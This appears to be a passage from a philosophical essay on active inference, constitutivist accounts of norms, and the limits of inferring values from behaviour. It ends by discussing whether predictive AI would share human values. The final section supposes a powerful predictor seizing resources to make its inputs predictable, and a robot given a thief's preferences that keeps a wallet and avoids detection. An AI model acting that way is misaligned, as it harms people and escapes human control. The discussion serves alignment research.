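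### Why be an agent of that kind?

Some work on active inference suggests that the theory itself implies how an agent "should" behave. *Normative active inference* (2025), a paper on how artificial agents might comply with the law, says that an agent "should" perceive and act in ways that minimise free energy because of the nature of its algorithm. It calls this intrinsic normativity and distinguishes it from laws and social norms, which come from outside the agent and may be broken by it.

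As a functional standard, this is no more troubling than the thermostat's. To support the normative claim, it would need real authority over the agent, which the philosophical school of constitutivism tries to find in the nature of agency. Velleman is a constitutivist because he thinks action aims at making sense to oneself. Christine Korsgaard, another constitutivist, thinks people constitute themselves by acting. Both hold that anyone who acts is subject to certain norms just by being an agent. If so, it would be pointless to ask why one should follow them.

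David Enoch objected in 2006 that we can still ask why we should be agents. He compares agency to chess. A chess player has to aim at checkmate, and this makes some moves correct and others mistakes. But if the building is about to collapse, the fact that advancing the rook is the correct move gives her no reason to advance it. Chess norms matter to her only if she has a reason to play. Enoch then imagines a "shmagent", who is very like an agent but lacks whatever feature is supposed to generate the norms and is content without it. In *Shmagency Revisited* (2010), he adds that norms built into agency may be just as arbitrary as the desires we happen to have.

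Constitutivists often reply that people can stop playing chess but can't stop being agents. *The Shmagency Question* (Silverstein 2015) defends constitutivism but rejects this reply, because people stop being agents whenever they fall asleep. They can also choose to stop, even though choosing is itself an action, just as they can leave an office even though they have to do something in the office first. Enoch points out that inescapability wouldn't help anyway. If someone is falling from a great height and can't stop, it makes little sense to ask whether she should be falling.

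Silverstein's own answer depends on whether the one asking is already an agent. If an agent asks whether to go on being one, she is asking an ordinary practical question, like whether to have a general anaesthetic. She can use the norms of agency to settle it, and they may even give her reason to stop. Someone who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends, for example, ends his agency for good reasons. If a non-agent asks, Silverstein thinks the question makes no sense, because only creatures that can act on the basis of reasoning have reasons for action. *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* similarly argues that agency could give agents authoritative reasons even if nobody has a reason to be an agent.

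Silverstein suggests that being a reason may simply consist in being suitably related to the aim of action, much as being water consists in being H2O. No further norm would then be needed to establish that something is a reason. Enoch's question resembles Moore's and can be answered in a similar way.

The answer is respectable for constitutivists, but it doesn't transfer well to prediction error. Silverstein ties reasons to reasoning, and he denies that squirrels have reasons for what they do. On the active inference account, squirrels and even birch trees minimise free energy, so minimising it can't be what makes a creature subject to reasons in his sense. A woman who can reason can ask whether she should reduce some prediction error, and her question makes sense because she asks it as an agent. To rule out her question, a theorist would have to show that practical reasoning itself aims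 at reducing prediction error. But the man in the earlier example, who expects to drink too much and takes less cash to prevent it, seems to reason well without that aim.

The proposed norm also gives too little guidance. When the woman predicts warmth and feels cold, she can remove the error by lighting the fire or by ceasing to predict warmth, and both satisfy "minimise prediction error". (Silverstein mentions Kieran Setiya's related complaint that the aim of action is too thin to answer most practical questions.) Active inference does settle which she should do, but only because someone has fixed her preference distribution. All the guidance then comes from that distribution, so by this norm a man whose distribution favours revenge should take revenge.

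### Acting wrongly by one's own lights

If agents minimise prediction error by nature, it is also unclear how they could ever fail to do what they should. A norm that nobody can break looks more like a law of physics. The reduction of preferences to predictions raises the same worry even outside morality, because people sometimes do what they think they shouldn't. For example, John may know that reading would serve him better but lift weights anyway.

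On the most radical predictive theory, the firmest prediction drives action directly, so there is no obvious way to describe John's mistake. If he lifts weights, his brain must have predicted lifting weights more firmly than reading. The theory equates how much he wants something with how firmly he predicts it, so he did what he most wanted. A defender could say that John's real standard is another prediction, perhaps a long-term one about the kind of person he is. But the defender would have to explain why this prediction sets his standard and the one that moved him doesn't. The explanation couldn't be its strength, because the prediction that moved him was stronger.

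The version of active inference with a separate preference distribution does better. In the cabin example, lighting the fire had the better score, yet at a precision of 1 the woman stays under the blanket about one night in five. By her own scores, those nights are mistakes. But the theory also treats those odds as the correct result of the calculation, and by that measure she is working perfectly. We can call staying under the blanket a mistake only if we take the scores as her standard, and the scores depend on her preferences as well as her predictions.

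Mistakes in belief are easier to describe. After the woman lifts the light log, her own model implies a 0.75 probability that it is dry. If she still thinks dry and damp are equally likely, her belief is mistaken by the standard of her own model, and that standard doesn't involve any preference.

*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) argues that an agent that minimises expected free energy still can't obey a norm, which means holding back without first comparing expected values. Suppose the woman has promised the cabin's owner not to burn his antique chair. Such an agent can keep the promise if burning the chair would lead to observations it disprefers, such as the owner's fury, but only while keeping the promise has lower expected free energy than breaking it. The paper calls this instrumental suspension. Adding a higher level to the brain's hierarchy of predictions doesn't help, according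 to the paper, because the higher level would only make another comparison.

This is a fair description of the difference between calculating and keeping one's word, but it is probably too strong as an objection to the reduction. Most people would burn the chair rather than freeze to death, and we don't usually conclude that their promises meant nothing to them. The paper also presents its claim as an account of what obeying a norm must involve, not as a finding about brains, so someone who thinks norms are weighty considerations rather than absolute barriers need not accept it. John's case involves no absolute barrier. He can act wrongly by his own standards as long as what he does differs from what his desires and beliefs together support.

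### Do beliefs already depend on norms?

In 2019 the AI researcher Jessica Taylor reversed Hume's problem by arguing that every "is" claim relies on at least one "ought" claim. If you believe there is a plate on the desk and ask yourself why, you will say that you can see it and that your eyes are working. But "working" means that your eyes are doing what they ought to do, which is to inform you about nearby objects. Mathematics also depends on norms, because people would have little reason to believe theorems if mathematicians didn't think they ought to check proofs.

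When commenters asked what she meant by "ought", Taylor borrowed from active inference. An agent believes that it should do something if it has a set point of making "I do this" true. She also limited her claim to agents that can reflect on where their beliefs come from, and gave a short argument about probability to show why reflection matters. Suppose you think there is an even chance that the plate is there, and that your eyes would report a plate whether or not there was one. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a plate given the report is

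(1 × 0.5)/1 = 0.5

So you can't coherently become certain of the plate based on that report. To trust a belief, you have to think its source tends to get things right.

Some commenters objected that Taylor's argument showed less than she claimed. They argued that cats find their way around furniture without any apparent views about what their eyes are for, that a computer program can prove theorems of arithmetic without accepting norms, and that people believed in plates long before anyone knew about the visual cortex. Taylor replied that cats and programs don't ask whether their beliefs are justified, and that a mathematician who relies on the program must follow norms to check that it works. The commenter who raised the cat example answered that most humans seldom ask this either, yet their beliefs are mostly accurate. If so, Taylor's thesis holds for justified belief in a demanding sense,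 but not for belief in general.

Another commenter suggested that her norms are conditional. "If you want accurate beliefs, check your proofs" is true, but it doesn't imply that someone who doesn't want accurate beliefs should check theirs. Taylor replied that she meant something closer to the commenter's second version, that people are very unlikely to end up with accurate beliefs unless they follow certain norms. She thought this was clearly true of checking proofs. The commenter had accepted that version too, but didn't see how it would be useful.

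Taylor also argued that a mathematician who commits fraud undermines her own knowledge, because her decision is evidence that earlier mathematicians decided the same way. When another commenter doubted this, Taylor described a hundred bureaucrats who keep a company's accounts one after another, all reasoning the same way and none knowing her place in the line. Each would like to falsify the accounts but would like even more to know how much money the company has. A bureaucrat who decides to falsify them should conclude that her predecessors probably did so too, and then she can't trust the figures in front of her. The argument works for people in her position, but few people are in it, since real fraudsters don't suppose that everyone before them reasoned exactly as they do. Even in the story, the bureaucrat has a reason to be honest only because she wants to know the figures.

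Taylor's argument doesn't cross the gap that Hume described, and she didn't claim that we can derive every "ought" from an "is". Suppose she is right that anyone with a justified belief about a plate must accept some norm. If a woman has such a belief, then she accepts a norm, but this is only another fact about her and doesn't imply that the norm is correct.

The argument is a problem for anyone who hopes to eliminate norms by reducing preferences to predictions. If the predictions have to be justified, justifying them requires norms about checking evidence and trusting one's eyes. A theorist can avoid this by treating predictions as brain states that cause movement, whether or not they are justified. On this view, the woman's prediction of warmth can get her out of bed even though it is false when she makes it and she has no evidence for it.

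## Can the facts about an agent settle what it values?

Someone can ask what the woman values without having an opinion about what she ought to do. This is a factual question, so watching her seems a reasonable way to answer it. If she switches on the heater every cold night, she presumably wants to be warm.

Inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of AI research, tries to build programs that infer what a person values from what they do. The program looks for a reward function, which gives each action in each situation a number for how much the person values it. But people forget things, plan badly and give in to temptation, so the program also has to estimate how well they pursue what they value. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that behaviour alone can't separate what people value from how well they pursue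 it.

### One heater, three women

Suppose three women live in identical cold flats, and each can switch her heater on or leave it off.

| Woman | Reward for on | Reward for off | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, values warmth | 1 | −1 | Takes the higher reward |
| Anti-rational, values cold | −1 | 1 | Takes the lower reward |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Switches heaters on out of habit |

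All three women switch the heater on, and we couldn't tell them apart by hiding the switch. The rational woman would search for it because she wants warmth, and the anti-rational one because searching is the worst thing she could do by her own standards. The third would search too, if her habit covers hidden switches.

Armstrong and Mindermann use "planner" to mean the procedure that turns a reward function into behaviour. Let π be what a person would do in every situation, R a reward function and p a planner. Together, p and R fit her behaviour if p(R) = π. They prove that for every π and every R, some p satisfies this equation. The proof takes one line, because p can produce π whatever R is. The indifferent woman has such a planner, and it would fit her behaviour equally well whether she valued cold, warmth or stamps.

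This differs from the harmless ambiguity in any utility function, where doubling all the numbers leaves the preferences unchanged. Here the rewards can be exact opposites, which matters to anyone who wants to help. Suppose a landlord can set the heating from outside, and knows only that his tenant is either the rational woman or the anti-rational one. If he chooses warmth with probability q, he can expect to fall short of the best result by

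Rational tenant: 2 × (1 − q)
Anti-rational tenant: 2 × q

One of these is always at least 1, which is half of the worst possible shortfall of 2. Armstrong and Mindermann take a general version of this result from earlier work. Whatever a helper does, under some reward function his shortfall is at least half the worst possible. By their theorem, that reward function fits the behaviour he has seen.

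The theorem assumes that the observer already knows how the environment works and everything the person would do in it, so more observation can't help. It also assumes that the observer has no other evidence and that any planner is possible. To avoid the theorem's conclusion, the observer has to rule out some planners or add another kind of evidence and an assumption about what it means.

Economists who infer preferences from choices assume a rational planner. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this as an approximation but point out that someone who fails at an achievable goal didn't necessarily want to fail. Many programs make the milder assumption that people choose each option with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value. This allows for random slips but not for repeated mistakes. Such a program will start to infer that a man likes missing his train if he misses it every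 morning because he always underestimates the walk.

Asking people what they want doesn't remove the need for assumptions. A woman may say that she would exercise if she were more rational, but her statement is also behaviour, and we have to decide whether she is sincere and whether she knows. Developers often train AI systems on people's judgements about which of two results is better. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, note that this method requires a model, stated or not, of how people make these judgements. They therefore studied whether researchers can influence people to express preferences that fit the model. This could make the inferences more accurate, but only by making the preferences people express conform more closely to the assumed model.

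### Is the simplest explanation the right one?

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is not an instance of the is-ought problem on the strict readings, since "she values warmth" is a fact about her. They describe it as one, but it more closely resembles the problem of induction. Every sunrise so far fits both the theory that the sun will rise tomorrow and the theory that today's sunrise was the last. We prefer the first theory partly because it is simpler, so perhaps we can also use simplicity to work out what people value.

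Armstrong and Mindermann's main claim is that simplicity can't settle what an agent values. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. Any planner and reward function that fit a woman's behaviour are enough to produce it, so the pair can't be much simpler than the behaviour. But some absurd pairs are hardly more complex than the behaviour. One consists of a planner that simply contains the behaviour and a reward of 0 for everything. Another combines a planner that takes the highest reward with a reward of 1 for whatever she does, like Shah's utility function for a rock. As Armstrong said in a talk, the simplest explanations of human behaviour include the theory that every decision people make is the best they could have made.

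Armstrong and Mindermann then argue, without claiming a proof, that the sensible pair is more complex, because it contains information about which choices are mistakes. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a sensible pair would have to specify how much of each price was bias. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, and they can change their minds when someone rewords the question.

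A critic on LessWrong replied that a similar argument would stop physicists from using simplicity. The history of the universe follows from its laws and its initial conditions. One could propose a degenerate theory in which the universe began empty and the only law is "then exactly this history happens", but few people conclude from this that simplicity is no guide to the laws of physics. The critic also pointed out that showing the sensible pair is complex doesn't show that it is more complex than the absurd ones. Suppose the shortest program for a woman's behaviour represents her goals and then plans how to achieve them. The absurd pairs contain her behaviour, so they would need that program too, plus a little more.

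Armstrong answered that physicists are trying to predict events, which doesn't require the further step of dividing behaviour into a reward and a planner. A commenter on another of his posts suggested that this division might help with prediction, and gave the example of hockey teams, which change ends between periods. To predict the second period, an observer who knows that each team wants to score in the other's goal only needs to learn that the teams have switched ends, but an observer with a list of the players' habits needs a new list.

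The critic is probably right that the paper doesn't establish how complex the sensible pair is, but the problem of opposite rewards remains. A program that describes the woman as choosing the most comfortable option is about as long as one that describes her as choosing the least uncomfortable, and the two make the same predictions. We normally treat these descriptions as equivalent because we assume that discomfort is bad for her. In the theorem's terms, the second could also describe a woman who values discomfort and is very bad at getting it. So even if we can use simplicity to identify which quantity her choices depend on, we still have to assume that she is trying to get it, rather than trying and failing to avoid it. This assumption about rationality is very safe for ordinary people, but no amount of observed behaviour could establish it.

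### Looking inside

Armstrong and Mindermann give an example where looking inside the agent seems to help. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens. Instead of folding, she calls, which means she matches his bet and they compare hands. Perhaps she wants money and has worked out from the cards that Bob probably can't beat her. Or perhaps she wants to seduce Bob by letting him win, and has inferred from his confident play that he has the tens. Her reward functions in the two cases are exact opposites, and she acts rationally in both.

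If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code. In one version, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half. In the other, she estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half. The code seems to settle what she wants, provided that the variable named "chance of winning" really represents her chance of winning. A brain has no variable names, so a neuroscientist would have to work out what each part represents.

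The researcher Steven Byrnes asked Armstrong whether a perfect model of the human brain would help with this problem, and guessed that it wouldn't without some further rule for getting from brain states to beliefs, preferences and biases. Armstrong later argued that even a complete wiring diagram doesn't determine which parts to label "beliefs" and which "preferences". We could swap the labels, or apply them to two short stretches of wire and treat the rest of the brain as machinery for selecting actions, which would bring back the indifferent woman. He suggested adding assumptions about what the labels mean, such as that preferences change more slowly than beliefs. This assumption has exceptions, since most people's taste in music changes faster than their belief that the sun will rise. Armstrong left open whether a few dozen such assumptions would together be enough, or whether beliefs,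 biases and preferences are too entangled in people for anyone to separate.

Suppose the researchers find something like a preference distribution, and a state in one man's brain assigns a probability of 0.99 to having clean hands. The state resists evidence and makes him wash his hands forty times a day, so active inference would count it as a goal. But the man hates washing and is paying a therapist to help him stop. Most people would say that he has a compulsion, and that what he values is being free of it. The state might instead be a habit he no longer notices, or he might wash only because he mistakenly believes that his hands carry a disease. The post *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment* describes someone whose model of the world strongly predicts failure and suffering, and who may act in ways that bring them about. Few of us would call that prediction a value, even though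 it drives what the person does. So even if Worley is right that desires come from set points, we would still need to know which set points to count as someone's values.

A formula doesn't avoid the choice. Oesterheld, in *Towards a Formalization of Hedonic Well-being in Physicalist World Models*, describes a method for reading goals from an agent's physical make-up. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that an agent has a certain utility function is proportional to that function's prior probability multiplied by how well suited the agent is to maximising it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that we give equal prior probabilities to two theories about the man, that he values clean hands above all and that he values a normal life. If his body and brain have a suitability of 0.8 for the first and 0.1 for the second, the method gives a probability of

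0.8/(0.8 + 0.1) = 0.89

that he values clean hands above all. The method treats the agent as rational, so it turns his compulsion into his deepest value. Oesterheld thinks this assumption works well enough to avoid immediate refutation when extracting preferences, though not when extracting beliefs, and suggests looking at the algorithm an organism carries out instead of all its physical details.

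An agent's values may also not all be found in one place. Aronowitz, in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, argues that an account of our values is incomplete if it identifies them with the brain's explicit representations of reward or expected value. As the title suggests, values may also affect which possibilities someone represents at all. A loyal friend, for example, may never consider betrayal, and so never give it a low score.

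There may still be a fact about what the man values. We might say that he values whatever he would still endorse after reflection, or whatever he would be glad to have. Researchers could in principle check whether the washing meets either definition, and either would probably classify it as a compulsion. Their measurements would settle what he values only if the definition they used was right, and they couldn't establish that by measurement.

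### Reward as evidence about values

People seem to have a similar problem working out their own values. Someone may think she wants to be a lawyer, try it and find that she doesn't. In 2024 John Wentworth and David Lorell proposed that people have beliefs about their own values and revise them in response to evidence. Since people don't seem able to learn what to value from facts about the outside world, Wentworth and Lorell suggested that the evidence comes from the brain's reward signals, such as pleasure and disgust. They treat these signals as evidence about a person's values, not as the values themselves, much as a thermometer reading is evidence of a fever.

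In their example, a diner tries escamoles, a Mexican dish, enjoys the first bite and concludes that they are good. Then someone tells him that they are ant larvae, and he feels disgusted and lowers his estimate. When he hears that they are healthy, he raises it again without any new feeling, because he already believes that he values health. Finally, he reflects that people are automatically averse to putting insects in their mouths. His disgust probably came from that aversion and is weak evidence about his values, so he partly reverses the earlier downgrade.

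Statisticians call the last step explaining away. Lorell compares it to a wet pavement, which suggests rain until you notice the sprinklers are on. Suppose the diner starts by thinking there is an even chance that escamoles conflict with his values and, independently, an even chance that he has an inborn aversion to insects. He would feel disgust if either were true.

Before the disgust: chance of a conflict with his values = 1/2
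After the disgust: (1/2)/(3/4) = 2/3
After learning that he has the aversion: 1/2

This is a good description of how people reconsider their tastes, and it explains how a strong feeling can fail to change someone's mind. But the calculation can't start without a link between reward and value. Suppose the diner believes he gets pleasure from 80 percent of the things he values and 20 percent of the things he doesn't. If he starts out undecided, an enjoyable bite raises his probability that he values escamoles from 0.5 to 0.8. A man who grew up believing that pleasures are temptations might reverse the two percentages, and the same bite would lower his probability to 0.2. Neither man can test his link by enjoying more things. Each could check whether he was later glad to have eaten what he enjoyed, but being glad is either another reward signal or another judgement about his values.

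So the proposal assumes a link between reward and value. If "values" refers to something in the diner's psychology, the link connects one fact about him to another, and he needs it just as a doctor needs to know which diseases cause a rash. If "values" means what is worth pursuing, he needs the premise that pleasant things tend to be worth having. Many people would accept that premise, but it is already a claim about what is worthwhile.

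Explaining away needs a further assumption about which causes count as the diner's values and which count as interference. One commenter described a sadist who feels good whenever he hurts someone but doesn't endorse hurting people and avoids it. We could attribute his pleasure to an accident of wiring and take his restraint as evidence of his values, or a cynic could attribute his restraint to a strict upbringing and take his pleasure as the evidence. The same choice between reward and planner arises here when the man interprets himself.

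Another commenter objected that learning about something implies that there is a fact to learn. Desires change as people think and gain experience, but he doubted that they converge on anything. Wentworth and Lorell's follow-up post, *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, concedes part of this. It describes values as "fictional" in the sense that they don't correspond to any physical thing. We see them only through our reward signals, as we see Harry Potter only through pages and screens. Readers can still be right or wrong about Harry. The books settle that he has a scar, but not how many hairs are on his head. If values are like this, a lifetime of reward signals might settle that a woman values her friends but leave no answer to whether she values them more than her work.

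### Would a predictive machine share human values?

If minds are prediction machines, an artificial one might learn human values simply by learning to predict humans. William Ratoff's *Can the predictive processing model of the mind ameliorate the value-alignment problem?* (2021) argues for a version of this idea. Ratoff worries that some people will not try to build AI systems that share our values, even if most developers do. He gives several reasons to expect any future AI with general intelligence to have a predictive architecture, including that it may be the easiest kind to build. He then argues that such a system would come to share people's moral motivations, such as valuing humanity and avoiding harm, whatever motivations it started with.

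The AI researcher Beren Millidge replied in 2022. As he reconstructs the argument, a predictive agent acts to reduce its prediction errors, and most of the human behaviour it learns from is fairly moral and includes no successful attempts to take over the world, so it would behave in much the same way. Millidge agrees that a system which only imitates the human record would probably be safe, since it might see how to seize power but would rate doing so as very unlike a human. He doubts that anyone would want to build one, because there are already plenty of average humans and people want very intelligent machines to do things that humans can't.

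Even his concession may be too generous for an agent that can affect what it has to predict. Kiefer (2025), in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, points out that a powerful system trained to predict its next input could in theory learn to take control of resources so that it received only easily predictable inputs. A system that matches a fixed record of human behaviour has no such incentive, because nothing it does will change the record. But an agent that reduces errors in its future observations can do so by making the world duller, which is the dark room problem on a much larger scale. (Kiefer doubts that a digital machine would want anything in the process. He argues that real desire requires hardware whose own physical fluctuations drive its thinking, as he believes they do in living things.)

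Millidge's main objection is that "minimise prediction error" doesn't specify a goal until we know what the error measures. If it measures the difference between what the agent observes and what it expected, the agent tries to predict well. If it measures the difference between the actual state of the world and a desired one, the agent tries to bring about whatever state the designer chose. Researchers who use predictive architectures for control use the second kind of error, storing the desired state as a prior distribution.

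Suppose a robot has watched a thousand people find wallets, and 700 of them returned the wallet to its owner. If the robot imitates people, it will return a wallet seven times in ten. Now suppose a thief gives it a preference distribution with 0.99 on having the wallet and 0.01 on not having it. Keeping the wallet has a surprisal of 0.01 and returning it has a surprisal of 4.61, so the robot keeps it. The robot still predicts people as well as before, and can use those predictions to avoid getting caught.

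Ratoff's conclusion is supposed to hold whatever motivations a system starts with, so he needs the robot to give up the thief's distribution as it learns. That would happen if the robot treated the distribution as an ordinary belief about how often it has wallets. But an agent that learns its preferences from what it observes will come to prefer whatever is common around it, as the agent on the frozen lake came to prefer the hole. Among honest people, the robot might become honest. A thief who wanted a dishonest robot could still get one by choosing which people it observes.
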